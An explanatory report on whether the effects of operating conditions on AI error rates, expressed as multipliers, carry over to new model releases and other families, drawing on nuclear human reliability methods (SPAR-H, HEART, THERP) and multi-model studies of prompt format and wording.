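# Do the effects of operating conditions on AI error rates carry over to new model versions and other model families?

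## Condition effects, multipliers and what it means for them to carry over

Quantitative risk analysts estimate how often a system will fail by combining the failure probabilities of its parts, such as pumps, valves, software and human operators. When one of the parts is an AI model, such as a language model that sorts patients' messages by urgency, they need an error rate for the model too. A single rate is rarely enough, because the same model may fail more often on a very long document than on a short one, and less often when it can call a calculator. One way to account for this is to measure the model's error rate once under ordinary conditions and multiply it by a factor for each condition that differs. But developers replace their models every few months and customers switch developers, so analysts have to decide whether the old factors still hold for the new model.

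### Baselines, effects and multipliers

A *condition* is a feature of the model's situation that an experimenter can vary while the task stays the same, such as prompt format, input length or tool access. The *baseline error rate* is the share of tasks the model fails under a stated reference condition, such as short inputs in a plain format with no tools. Human reliability analysts calculate error rates in the same way. Jamshidi and Sadeghi (2021), in *Neural Network Based Human Reliability Analysis Method in Production Systems*, calculate the probability of error by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities for error.

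A *condition effect* is the change in a model's error rate when one condition changes and the tasks stay the same. An analyst can express it as a difference in percentage points or as a *multiplier*, which is the error rate under the condition divided by the baseline error rate. A multiplier above 1 means the condition raises the error rate, and one below 1 means it lowers it. The analyst also has to record the baseline condition, because a multiplier of 3 for "long inputs" means little to readers who don't know how short the baseline inputs were.

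Multipliers reduce the number of experiments needed to estimate error rates. Eight conditions, each either present or absent, make 256 combinations, and measuring the error rate for every combination would take 256 experiments. With multipliers, nine are enough, one for the baseline and one for each condition. The reduction is especially useful when error rates are low, because each experiment then requires many tasks. A model that fails 1% of the time has to attempt about 10,000 tasks to produce a hundred failures. Using multipliers this way assumes that the effects of the conditions multiply, so that long inputs, for example, increase the error rate by the same proportion whether or not the model has tools.

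### The precedent in human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers took this approach to human error decades ago. They call a circumstance that raises or lowers the probability of human error, such as stress or time pressure, a *performance-shaping factor*. Boring and Blackman (2007) recount in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* that analysts using many of the early methods looked for the closest match to their task in a catalogue of example tasks and used its error probability. The catalogues were inflexible and the matches were often poor. Simplified methods kept a very short list of tasks and used performance-shaping factors to represent the detail.

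One of these is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which dates from 1995 and grew out of a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) programme. It divides tasks into diagnosis, with a nominal error probability of 0.01, and action, with one of 0.001. Diagnosis covers all mental work, from interpreting instruments to deciding to act, and action covers carrying out the decision. Boring and Blackman trace the diagnosis value to an older handbook's median for a control-room crew with 30 minutes to find a fault, and the action value to sources that include a 1975 estimate of how often someone operates a switch by mistake. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating corresponds to a multiplier, and the analyst multiplies the nominal probability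 by all eight.

Suppose a crew has to diagnose a fault and has barely enough time, which carries a multiplier of 10. The error probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1. If the written procedure is also poor (5), it becomes 0.5. If the crew has little relevant training as well (10), the product is 5, which cannot be a probability. For such cases Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, prescribe a correction:

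HEP = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

Here HEP is the human error probability, N is the nominal probability, and F is the product of all the multipliers. With N = 0.01 and F = 500, HEP is 5 / 5.99, or about 0.83.

The correction keeps the answer below 1 by multiplying the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by F, whereas the plain product multiplies the probability. The two results are nearly equal when errors are rare but diverge when errors are common. An analyst who follows the rule literally therefore gets a sudden drop where the correction starts to apply. A combined factor of 100 turns a nominal failure probability of 0.01 into certain failure, while a worse combined factor of 125 triggers the correction and gives 0.56. So "multiply by the factor" has two meanings even in the field it comes from, and the choice between them matters most where errors are frequent.

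Analysts using IDHEAS-ECA, a later NRC method, still calculate an error probability from cognitive failure modes and what the agency now calls performance-influencing factors. This continued use doesn't establish how well the evidence supports the human multipliers, and Boring and Blackman themselves warn that the factors may not multiply or act independently.

### Three grades of carrying over

A condition effect *carries over* if it holds, within a stated tolerance, for a model on which nobody has measured it. It can carry over to three degrees. *Stability of sign* means that a condition that harmed the old model also harms the new one, and a condition that helped still helps. *Stability of rank* means that conditions keep their order, so the most damaging one remains the most damaging. *Stability of size*, the most demanding of the three, means that the multiplier keeps its value.

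An invented example shows how they can differ. A developer replaces a model with a new release that makes far fewer mistakes, and a customer tests both models on the same tasks, with short inputs and with very long ones.

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error rate (short inputs) | 10% | 2% |
| Error rate with long inputs | 20% | 10% |
| Multiplier | 2 | 5 |
| Added error | 10 points | 8 points |

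The sign is stable, since long inputs raise the error rate of both releases. Suppose that an odd prompt format raises the old release's error rate from 10% to 15% and the new one's from 2% to 4%. Then the rank is stable too, because long inputs are the worse of the two conditions on both releases. The size is not stable by any reasonable tolerance. An analyst who measured the new release's baseline but kept the old multiplier of 2 would predict a 4% error rate on long inputs, but the true rate is 10%.

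How stable the effects must be depends on the decision. The sign of an effect is enough for a rule such as "keep inputs short", and the rank order of effects is enough to choose which condition to test or fix first. A risk model that multiplies numbers together also needs the size of each effect to carry over.

The table also shows that the effect of long inputs grew when measured by the multiplier but shrank when measured by added error. Both results are correct. Added error equals the baseline times the multiplier minus one, so when the baseline changes, at least one of the two must change as well, unless the condition has no effect. The same thing happens in medicine when patients start from different risks. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a treatment for high blood pressure that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in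 two groups of patients. It lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the group that started at 15 in 1,000, and by 8 percentage points in the group that started at 2 in 10. SPAR-H analysts seldom have to think about this because the nominal probabilities stayed the same through all three versions of the method, whereas an AI model's baseline can change with every release.

Multipliers can also be expected to rise as models improve, even if a condition does the same damage as before. In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) consider a harmful exposure that never prevents the bad outcome and that acts independently of the causes of the background risk. Under those assumptions, which they call strong, the ratio of the success rate with the exposure to the success rate without it is stable. In the invented example, long inputs make the old release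 fail one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise get right, which lowers its success rate from 90% to 80%. If they did the same to the new release, its error rate would rise from 2% to about 13%, a multiplier of more than 6. Its error rate in the example rises only to 10%, so long inputs make it fail about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise get right. By this measure the new release handles long inputs slightly better than the old one, although its multiplier is 5 rather than 2.

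The choice of scale changes the size of a condition's effect but has little effect on its sign or rank. A condition that adds errors does so on every one of these scales, and two conditions with the same baseline rank in the same order whether one subtracts or divides.

Some apparent changes are also just noise from how the test questions are worded. The *wording spread* is the range of a score, or of the difference between two models' scores, over several wordings of the same task. If rewording alone changes a score by five points, a three-point change in a condition effect between releases is weak evidence that the effect itself has changed. A customer who wants to know whether it has therefore needs an *anchor set*, a fixed set of tasks run under the same conditions on the old and new models.

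### What changes when the model changes

A *release* is one dated version of a model. *Successive releases* are versions in the same product line, each replacing the one before it. A *model family* is the set of models that one developer builds in one line, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Alibaba's Qwen. A new version number can cover changes to the model itself and to the system around it.

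Changes in training data are the hardest for outsiders to see. A newer release has usually been trained on newer text, which may include the questions that testers use. If it does, the baseline error rate falls on the familiar wording, but the error rate on unusual wording does not. The multiplier for unusual wording then rises, even though the model has become no worse at handling it.

Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model follows instructions and carries out tasks, can change the effect of a given style of prompt. According to gentic.news, Anthropic warned that skills (files of written instructions that an agent loads for a task) made for earlier models were often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, and could "degrade output quality". If that is right, detailed instructions that used to reduce errors now add them, which would mean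 their effect has changed sign, but the warning did not include error rates. Anthropic advises in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* that existing Fable 5 prompts should work well unchanged, apart from a handful of differences in behaviour. The baseline error rate also does not always fall with a new model. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, it found undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than in other recent Claude models.

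The reasoning budget, meaning how much text a model may generate for itself before it answers, can change without the customer adjusting it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives a default effort level of "high" for Fable 5.2, against "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5. After a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, a request that omits the setting still succeeds, but it runs one level higher, and the change shows only in cost, speed and results. The guide also reports an effect that did not carry over from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. A prompt line telling the model to answer without deliberating usually works on Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. If a customer relied on that line to stay within a tight output limit, Fable 5.2 may reach the limit before it writes any answer, which a test would score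 as a failure.

Tool interfaces also change between model versions. Customers could force Fable 5 to call a tool, but Fable 5.1 and 5.2 return an error, so an experiment that measured the effect of tool use by forcing the call cannot run on them unchanged. An earlier version of Anthropic's computer-use tool also fails with Fable 5.2 on every platform except Amazon Bedrock.

The last item is the serving software, which sits between the customer's request and the model. It can include safety filters that decline a request and fallback rules that send it to a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers of Fable 5 had some test prompts refused and others sent to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. An error rate from such a test describes the whole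 service, so a condition that triggers the filter more often will appear to make the model worse.

Anthropic advises customers who move to Fable 5.2 to compare effort levels again on their own tests. This is sensible advice, since Anthropic knows what it changed, but we can't tell from it how often the new comparison would give a different result from the old one.

Model families differ in all of these things at once, and also in network design, how the model splits text into units, and the developer's idea of a good response. The condition itself can differ too, so "with tools" can be a somewhat different treatment on one family than on another. For example, LiteLLM, a software gateway that lets one program call many developers' models, has to translate OpenAI's setting for compulsory tool use into Anthropic's nearest equivalent, and the translated request fails after the change in Fable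 5.1.

### Another operator, or another population?

Human reliability analysts use multipliers that describe a population of operators, so they do not measure a new set for each person hired. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to judge the available time by how an average operator would perform, and point out that nobody can predict which individual will face the emergency. People handle stress differently, but licensed operators have similar bodies and training, so a new operator belongs to a population that analysts already know something about. There are doubts, however, about how far that population extends. Jamshidi and Sadeghi, who studied a lathe workshop, object that SPAR-H gives a shortage of time the same weight whatever the system or surroundings.

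Past measurements are a fair guide to a new model if that model is like another operator from the same population. The analyst can then take the average multiplier over earlier models and use a *prediction interval* to allow for the spread among them. This interval is the range expected to contain the effect in a new model, and it is wider than the confidence interval for the average effect. If the new model comes from a different population, the old multipliers can at most suggest what to measure.

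The analogy is imperfect, mostly in ways that call for more caution with models. A power plant rotates its crews, so a crew that copes unusually badly with stress is on shift only part of the time. A hospital that installs one release uses it for every message, so if that release reacts unusually badly to long inputs, the higher error rate applies to every long message. Each release may also inherit much from the one before, which ought to make neighbouring releases similar. But because releases come in order, a multiplier can drift steadily as the baseline falls, and the average over past releases will then differ from the next release's multiplier in a predictable direction.

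The answer may differ between conditions, and between switching to a new version and switching to another model family. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 could be like two operators from one population even if Claude and GPT are not. Finding out requires comparing the size of a condition's effect with how much that effect varies between releases of one family and between families.

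## Human reliability factors: what the validation studies show

Human reliability analysts have used some of their multipliers for 30 years or more, which shows that they kept the same numbers, not that human factors are more stable than AI factors. Confirming that a multiplier still holds requires measuring the effect again, and researchers have done that for few of the human multipliers. The evidence is fairly good on which conditions make people err more, but much weaker on how much more.

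The effects of operating conditions on human error can reasonably be expected to last, because human attention and memory change very slowly. A night without sleep, for example, probably harms an operator today about as much as it did in 1985. Power plants also select their operators and train them to a common standard, so a new crew resembles the population that the multipliers describe.

Analysts also reuse multipliers because measuring them again is expensive, whether or not the multipliers are stable. To check whether a condition doubles an error rate of 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 attempts with the condition and as many without it, by a standard sample-size calculation (5% significance, 80% power). *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a journal paper on two simulator studies, says that even 14 crews is a large sample in control-room simulators.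 Analysts might have re-measured their multipliers far more often if crews were as cheap to test as language models.

### Where the numbers came from

The oldest of the widely used tables come from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. The handbook gives error probabilities for small steps of a task and tables for adjusting them to the circumstances. Nuclear plants had recorded few errors in a usable form, so Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on their own judgement and on figures from other kinds of work. The NRC was then comparing several ways of estimating error probabilities, and in March 1983 it published procedures for getting estimates from experts.

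SPAR-H came after THERP, and its developers calibrated its two nominal probabilities against existing methods. The two methods are therefore not independent, so agreement between them is weak evidence for either.

Jerry Williams proposed HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in 1985. It has nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a multiplier. The multipliers range from about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task to about 1.2 for ill health and lower still for a few others. Each is a maximum. The analyst judges what proportion of the full condition is present, from 0 to 1, and scales the multiplier accordingly:

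applied factor = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

For example, restoring a system to its normal state by following a procedure has a nominal error probability of 0.003. An analyst might judge that the operator is somewhat inexperienced (maximum 3, proportion 0.4), has to use a technique opposite to the usual one (maximum 6, proportion 1) and has a poor grasp of the risk (maximum 4, proportion 0.8). The applied factors are then 1.8, 6 and 3.4, and the error probability is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4, or 0.11. A colleague who halved all three proportions would get 0.03 from the same published multipliers. So analysts can enter different factors into the risk model even when the table stays fixed for decades.

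The NRC's newer methods draw on IDHEAS-DATA, a database of human error in 27 tables. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the database's compilers analyse the tasks in each source, identify the kind of mental failure involved, match the circumstances to the method's list of factors and assess the uncertainty. They also note other factors that were present, which matters because conditions in real workplaces rarely change one at a time. One sample entry gives a 50% error rate for dispensing medicines with inadequate time, training and procedures, so nobody could calculate a multiplier for time pressure alone from it.

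Four of the sample entries are based on expert judgement and cover two kinds of failure. Operators wrongly dismiss critical data with a probability of 0.0016 if they have not formed a biased expectation and 0.25 if they have, a multiplier of about 156. For stopping data collection too early, the probabilities are 0.00035 and 0.0082, a multiplier of about 23. The condition is nearly the same in both cases, but the first multiplier is almost seven times the second. Human multipliers can therefore depend heavily on the task, apart from any change over time.

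### Thirty years of HEART

Bell and Williams (2016) came closest to re-measuring a whole table in their review of HEART, *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. They searched about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources for experiments on the conditions in the table. They kept the 180 papers that had at least ten participants per condition, used people representative of the working population and reported errors rather than, say, reaction times. For each condition in the table, they looked at how the results clustered and used expert judgement to estimate the worst case.

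Of the 38 conditions and multipliers, 32 were judged fit for purpose and six were revised upwards. Two new conditions were added: distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day, with a multiplier of 2.4 between the body's best and worst hours.

| Condition | Original multiplier | Revised multiplier | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 | A few studies, from 1.02 to 2.2 |
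| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 | Very few studies, one of them at 2.2 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 | Includes a study of cold, at 1.4 and 1.9 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 per 24 hours of lost sleep | Many studies |
| Unnecessary extra team members | 1.03 | 1.2 | One study of driving tests, at 1.29 |
| Age, for recall and detection tasks | 1.02 | 1.16 per ten years | About 15 papers |

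Bell and Williams judged 32 of the 38 multipliers fit for purpose. They count a multiplier as fit either when new evidence supports it or when they found nothing to challenge it, and they do not say how many fall into each group. One of the 32 is for conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, which by their own account nobody has studied systematically, so that multiplier remains in use without having been confirmed.

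A maximum is also easier to defend than an average. If the table gives a maximum of 4 for distraction, experimental results anywhere from 2 to 4 are consistent with it, even though they vary by a factor of two. An AI risk model that estimates the expected error rate would need the average effect and its spread. Williams also had a possible conflict of interest, since he invented the method and his consultancy paid for part of the review, though the review does report plenty of gaps.

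Bell and Williams conclude that the open questions are about the size of the effects, not whether the conditions matter or how they rank. The direction of the effects does look secure, but the ranking is a little less certain than they suggest, since their own revisions move inconsistent displays from just below emotional stress to well above it. Conditions that are far apart will probably stay in the same order. For example, they put time pressure at about 11 and boredom at about 1.4, and reversing that order would take a great deal of new evidence.

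### Estimates against known error rates

Barry Kirwan and colleagues published a test of complete methods in 1997. Thirty practitioners each estimated the error probabilities of thirty tasks, without knowing the true values that the researchers had. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a method from the nuclear chemical industry. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*, a later application of HEART in hospitals, gives the main results. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value averaged 72% and ranged from 60% to 87%. The estimates correlated significantly with the true values overall, and 23 of the individual correlations were significant. No method was clearly better than the others.

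This was a success for the methods, because error probabilities span several orders of magnitude and the practitioners could tell likely errors from unlikely ones. But a factor of ten is a wide margin. If the true probability is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as accurate, and more than a quarter of the estimates still fell outside the margin. An analyst could replace a multiplier of 2 with one of 4 and hardly affect the score. The test also assessed the choice of task type, the nominal probability, the multipliers and the practitioner's judgement together, so a good result does not validate any single multiplier.

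### Predictions against simulator crews

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared predictions from human reliability analysis (HRA) with the behaviour of working crews. Fourteen licensed crews handled accidents in a control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, who did not know the results, used various methods to predict how often crews would fail at 15 defined actions. The researchers who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions either.

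Each accident had an easy and a hard version. In one pair, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate the leaking generator. The hard version added a break in a steam line and the failure of the radiation indicators that would normally reveal the leak. All 14 crews succeeded in the easy version, and 7 of 14 failed in the hard one.

This is strong evidence that the hard conditions raise the error rate, but almost no information about the multiplier. No failures in 14 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of 19% (the upper limit at 95% confidence) or 0.1%. If the rate in the hard version is 50%, the multiplier could be less than 3 or as much as 500. The studies' organisers were well aware of this problem, relied mainly on qualitative comparisons, and used wide uncertainty ranges for the failure rates.

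Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest actions, even when judged against those wide ranges. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions* reports that a notable number of predictions for these actions fell below the bottom of the range, while most predictions for the easier ones fell inside it. The easier actions were a weaker test, because the range spanned about three orders of magnitude for actions that no crew failed. Some teams' predicted failure probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten between actions that no crew failed and actions that most crews failed.

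The methods also disagreed with one another. *Assessment* dropped the highest and lowest estimate for each action, and the remaining predictions still differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 in the tube-rupture accidents and about 10 in the accidents where the plant lost its feedwater. No method was consistently more cautious than the rest. The NRC traces part of the error to performance-shaping factors. Teams chose different factors for the same situation and weighted them differently, and some methods had no factor for an influence that clearly affected the crews. In some cases the analysts identified the right difficulties but did not raise the failure probability accordingly.

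The NRC ran a follow-up, the US HRA Empirical Study, to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. At least two teams applied each of four methods. Four crews from an American plant took part, and the nine teams of analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. The predictions agreed better than in the first study, but teams using the same method still reached different numbers, and some that reached similar numbers did so for different reasons. They disagreed, for instance, about whether a crew was more likely to misdiagnose the problem or to carry out the response badly. The two SPAR-H teams were less consistent with each other than the two that used ASEP, a shortened version of THERP, so SPAR-H's fixed table of multipliers evidently does not guarantee that different teams will get the same result.

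Some of the analysts had worried that results from European crews would not apply to American ones. The NRC found similar variability in both groups and no strong evidence of a difference. This is mildly reassuring about applying results from one population of trained operators to another, but a sample of four crews from one plant was unlikely to reveal any but a very large difference.

### How much crews differ

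Although the crews in these studies had licences, common training and detailed emergency procedures, they moved through the procedures at different speeds and by different routes, and they divided the work and shared information differently. In one of the feedwater accidents, the procedure told crews to begin emergency cooling once the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the gauges had stuck slightly above 12% while the real level dropped to zero. Some crews were so absorbed in trying to restore the feedwater that they did not react to the level readings before the generators ran dry.

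Most methods deal with differences between crews by describing a "representative" crew. This works if crews perform close to the average, but it works badly if a condition makes some crews fail and does not affect others, because then there is no typical crew. The simulator results cannot show which of these is closer to the truth, because each crew faced each version of an accident only once. Seven failures among 14 crews could mean that half the crews were certain to fail or that every crew had an even chance of failing. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities for an AI model by running the same release on the same task many times.

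The feedwater accidents also cast doubt on whether failing at one action makes a crew more likely to fail at the next. Many of the teams applied THERP's dependence rule, which assumes that after a failure the chance of failing at the next action is at least as high as usual, and often higher. In the simulator, every crew that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged, and the teams' predictions for this later deadline were too pessimistic. This suggests that the rule gives too little weight to new information. It does not prove that failing once made the crews more careful, because the later deadline gave them more time and clearer signals.

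### Multiplying or adding

Methods also differ in how they combine several factors. HEART and SPAR-H multiply them, and SPAR-H includes a correction that keeps the resulting probability below 1. IDHEAS-ECA, the later NRC method, by default adds up the amounts by which its weights exceed 1. In the HEART example above, multiplying the three applied factors gives 36.7 and a probability of 0.11, while adding their excesses (0.8, 5 and 2.4) to 1 gives 9.2 and a probability of 0.028, about a quarter as much. The choice matters little when the effects are small. Multipliers of 1.2 for each of three sleepless days combine to 1.73 by multiplication and 1.6 by addition.

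Bell and Williams call HEART an "additive factors" method, which is slightly confusing because it multiplies the factors (the two descriptions agree only on a logarithmic scale). They gathered evidence on how the factors combine but left it for other papers. The simulator studies do not help much either, because the hard version of an accident introduced several difficulties at once. A proper test needs four groups: one with neither condition, one with each condition alone, and one with both. If two conditions multiply the error rate by 3 and by 4 separately, the group with both should show 12 times the baseline rate under multiplication and 6 times under addition. The rule that fits one pair of conditions may not fit another, since two conditions that strain the same mental resource could well interact differently from two that do not.

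A fatigue multiplier estimated in a noisy room may already include some of the effect of noise. An analyst who also multiplies by a separate factor for noise counts that part twice, and the estimate will seem not to carry over even if people respond to fatigue and noise as they did before.

### New industries and digital control rooms

Bell and Williams recommend HEART for any industry in which human reliability matters, but specialists have often preferred to adapt it, as in a railway version that Bell and Williams cite. In *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, Gibson and Kirwan present a version for air traffic control, with its own data, types of behaviour and performance-shaping factors, and try it on three real safety cases. Controllers' attention works like anyone else's, but their tasks and common sources of trouble differ enough from those of reactor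 operators that a new set of numbers seemed worthwhile.

The move from analogue to digital control rooms raises the same problem within a single industry. Gauges and switches have fixed places on an analogue panel, whereas operators in a digital room call up displays on a screen, select controls with a pointer and may follow a procedure that the computer presents step by step. This removes some opportunities for error, such as grabbing the neighbouring switch, and creates others, such as acting on the wrong display. The nominal error probability can therefore change even if the operators stay the same. This applies especially to values based on old data about switches, as SPAR-H's value for actions partly is.

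The conditions change too. When the early tables appeared, "poor ergonomics" meant badly placed or badly labelled instruments, but on a screen it may mean that the operator has to search through several pages for one reading. If an analyst uses the same "poor ergonomics" multiplier for both control rooms, it describes a different comparison in each. Training may also matter more while crews are getting used to the new system than it does afterwards.

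So the human case differs less from the AI case than it first appears. Operators stay much the same, but a change in their equipment is enough to put an old multiplier in doubt. In 2018, *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, a presentation by Bye for the Halden Reactor Project, still listed the difference between digital and analogue systems among the basic questions that needed data.

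## Experiments on many models at one time: prompt format and wording

Language models are much cheaper to test than control-room crews, so researchers can give several models the same tasks under the same conditions and compare the effects. Most of these experiments have varied the format or wording of the prompt. Typing errors and missing words raise the error rate of every model tested, though by different amounts. Arbitrary choices of format, such as JSON or Markdown, lower the error rate of some models and raise that of others, so even the direction of their effect does not reliably carry over.

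### Early experiments on prompt format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied prompt details that should make no difference to a reader, such as the punctuation after a label like "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization, and whether the answer options had letters, numbers or Roman numerals. They wrote rules for generating formats with the same meaning and drew ten at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models included Llama 2 in three sizes and Falcon 7B with and without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions).

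The median wording spread, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst format, was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. These spreads are lower limits, because testing more formats can only widen the range. Sclar and colleagues expected the spread to grow by at least five points on about 17% of tasks if they doubled the number of formats to 20. Two models' spreads are therefore comparable only if both models were tested on the same number of formats.

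Even with a large spread on every model, the effects could carry over if the same formats did well or badly on each. Sclar and colleagues measured how often the worse of two formats on one model was also the worse on a second model. This happened 57% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13B, 56% for Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B, and 61% for Falcon 7B with and without instruction tuning, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

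Noise explains some of this disagreement, because many formats are nearly equally good and their ranking depends on sampling error, but it does not explain all of it. When Llama 2 13B and 70B were at least two points apart in one format, the trailing model led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals. These reversals mean that the change of format affected the two models differently.

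*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested four formats that developers choose between in practice (plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON) on two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changing from Markdown to JSON cut the error rate of one GPT-3.5 version from 50% to 40%, a multiplier of 0.81. The same change raised the error rate of the newer GPT-4 version from 19% to 26%, a multiplier of 1.39. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, JSON was the best format for both GPT-3.5 versions and by far the worst for the older GPT-4 version, which solved 76% of the problems with plain text and 22% with JSON.

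The ranking of formats was much more consistent across the four models when the task was translating code between programming languages. Plain text gave every model its lowest score on all three of these tests. On C#-to-Java translation, JSON gave every model its highest score, 7 to 15 points above plain text. So even with the same models, the ranking of formats can be stable across models on one task and reverse on another.

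He and colleagues also compared two models' sets of best formats (those with no statistically significant difference between them) by dividing the number of formats in both sets by the number in either set. The overlap was above 0.7 for the two GPT-3.5 versions, but often below 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With only four formats, an overlap below 0.2 means the models had no best format in common. The high overlap between the GPT-3.5 versions is not very informative either, since they were chosen to compare limits on input length and their scores are almost identical throughout.

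The effect of prompt format also varies between models when they grade text. *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs* (Leiter and Eger, 2024) tested more than 720 prompt templates on seven models that graded translations and summaries. Some models agreed better with human graders when the prompt asked for a verbal label, and others when it asked for a number. A template's median performance predicted well how it would do on new datasets and tasks, so some effects carried over to new material more easily than to new models.

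### Do models agree on the best prompt?

Two other studies from 2024 had similar results. According to Vera Zúñiga's *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), Voronov and colleagues found that the best prompt templates do not transfer between models, even within one family. Cao and colleagues ranked prompts with the same meaning by each model's performance and found that the rankings agreed only weakly across models (Kendall's W of 0.238).

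Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Suppose that m models each give a ranking of n prompts. For each prompt, one adds up its ranks on all the models. S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, and

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

If three prompts rank 1, 2, 3 on one model, 1, 3, 2 on a second and 2, 1, 3 on a third, their rank totals are 4, 6 and 8. The sum of squared deviations from the mean total, S, is then 8, and Kendall's W is 0.44. In two of the three possible comparisons between prompts, the better prompt differs between the second and third models, even though this W looks like fair agreement.

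W is easy to overrate because random rankings by m models give a value of 1/m on average. The average rank correlation between two models is (mW − 1) / (m − 1), or only 0.17 in the example. With a W of 0.238, it would be 0.15 for ten models and below 0.238 for any number of models. The prompt that worked best on one model is therefore a weak predictor of which will work best on another.

Effects seem to agree better across models when the change removes information. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the prompts of BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, and measured how far each deletion moved each of eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models towards yes or no. For the median pair of models, the effects on one accounted for 45% of the variation in the effects on the other (a correlation of about 0.67). This share ranged from 3%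 for the worst pair to 83% for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

This is probably because a deleted sentence may have contained the answer, which would affect any model reading the passage, whereas a colon matters only through patterns a model learned in training. But the effects of deletions were still less consistent across models than the answers themselves, for which median agreement was 72%. Two models can therefore give similar answers, and so have similar baseline error rates, but respond differently to a change in conditions.

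### Damaged text and added text

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Brittlebench*. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three Qwen 3 models and three Llama models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, altering the questions in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. They had a language model check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest alterations, and it found five in which crucial information was lost.

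Dividing the average error rate after each alteration by the baseline error rate gives the multipliers below. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Baseline error rate | Typing errors | Runs of extra spaces | Quotation marks around the prompt | Persona | Added explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 1.36 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
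| Qwen 3 32B | 18.5% | 1.41 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 21.5% | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 24.3% | 1.38 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.6% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.3% | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.5% | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.97 |

Typing errors raised the error rate of all eight models. Deleting common words such as "the" and "of" did too, multiplying it by 1.11 to 1.32. In a smaller test, damaging words also lowered the accuracy of one model each from the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. The direction of these effects is about as consistent as any in this literature. But the typing errors were severe, because each word had a 50% chance of containing one. Occasional typos would raise the error rate less.

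Added text had less consistent effects. A persona, which assigns the model a role, made almost no difference to Qwen 3 8B but raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B by about a quarter. An added explanation of the question raised GPT-5's error rate and slightly lowered the error rates of both Llama 3.1 models. Rewording the question without adding anything also raised GPT-5's error rate and lowered those of the Llama 3.1 models, but it hardly affected the other models.

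The ranking of the conditions did not carry over between models either. Of the five conditions in the table, typing errors were the worst for four models, quotation marks for three, and runs of spaces for Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who had tested only Claude would have advised users to fix their spacing first, which would have done little for Qwen 3 8B.

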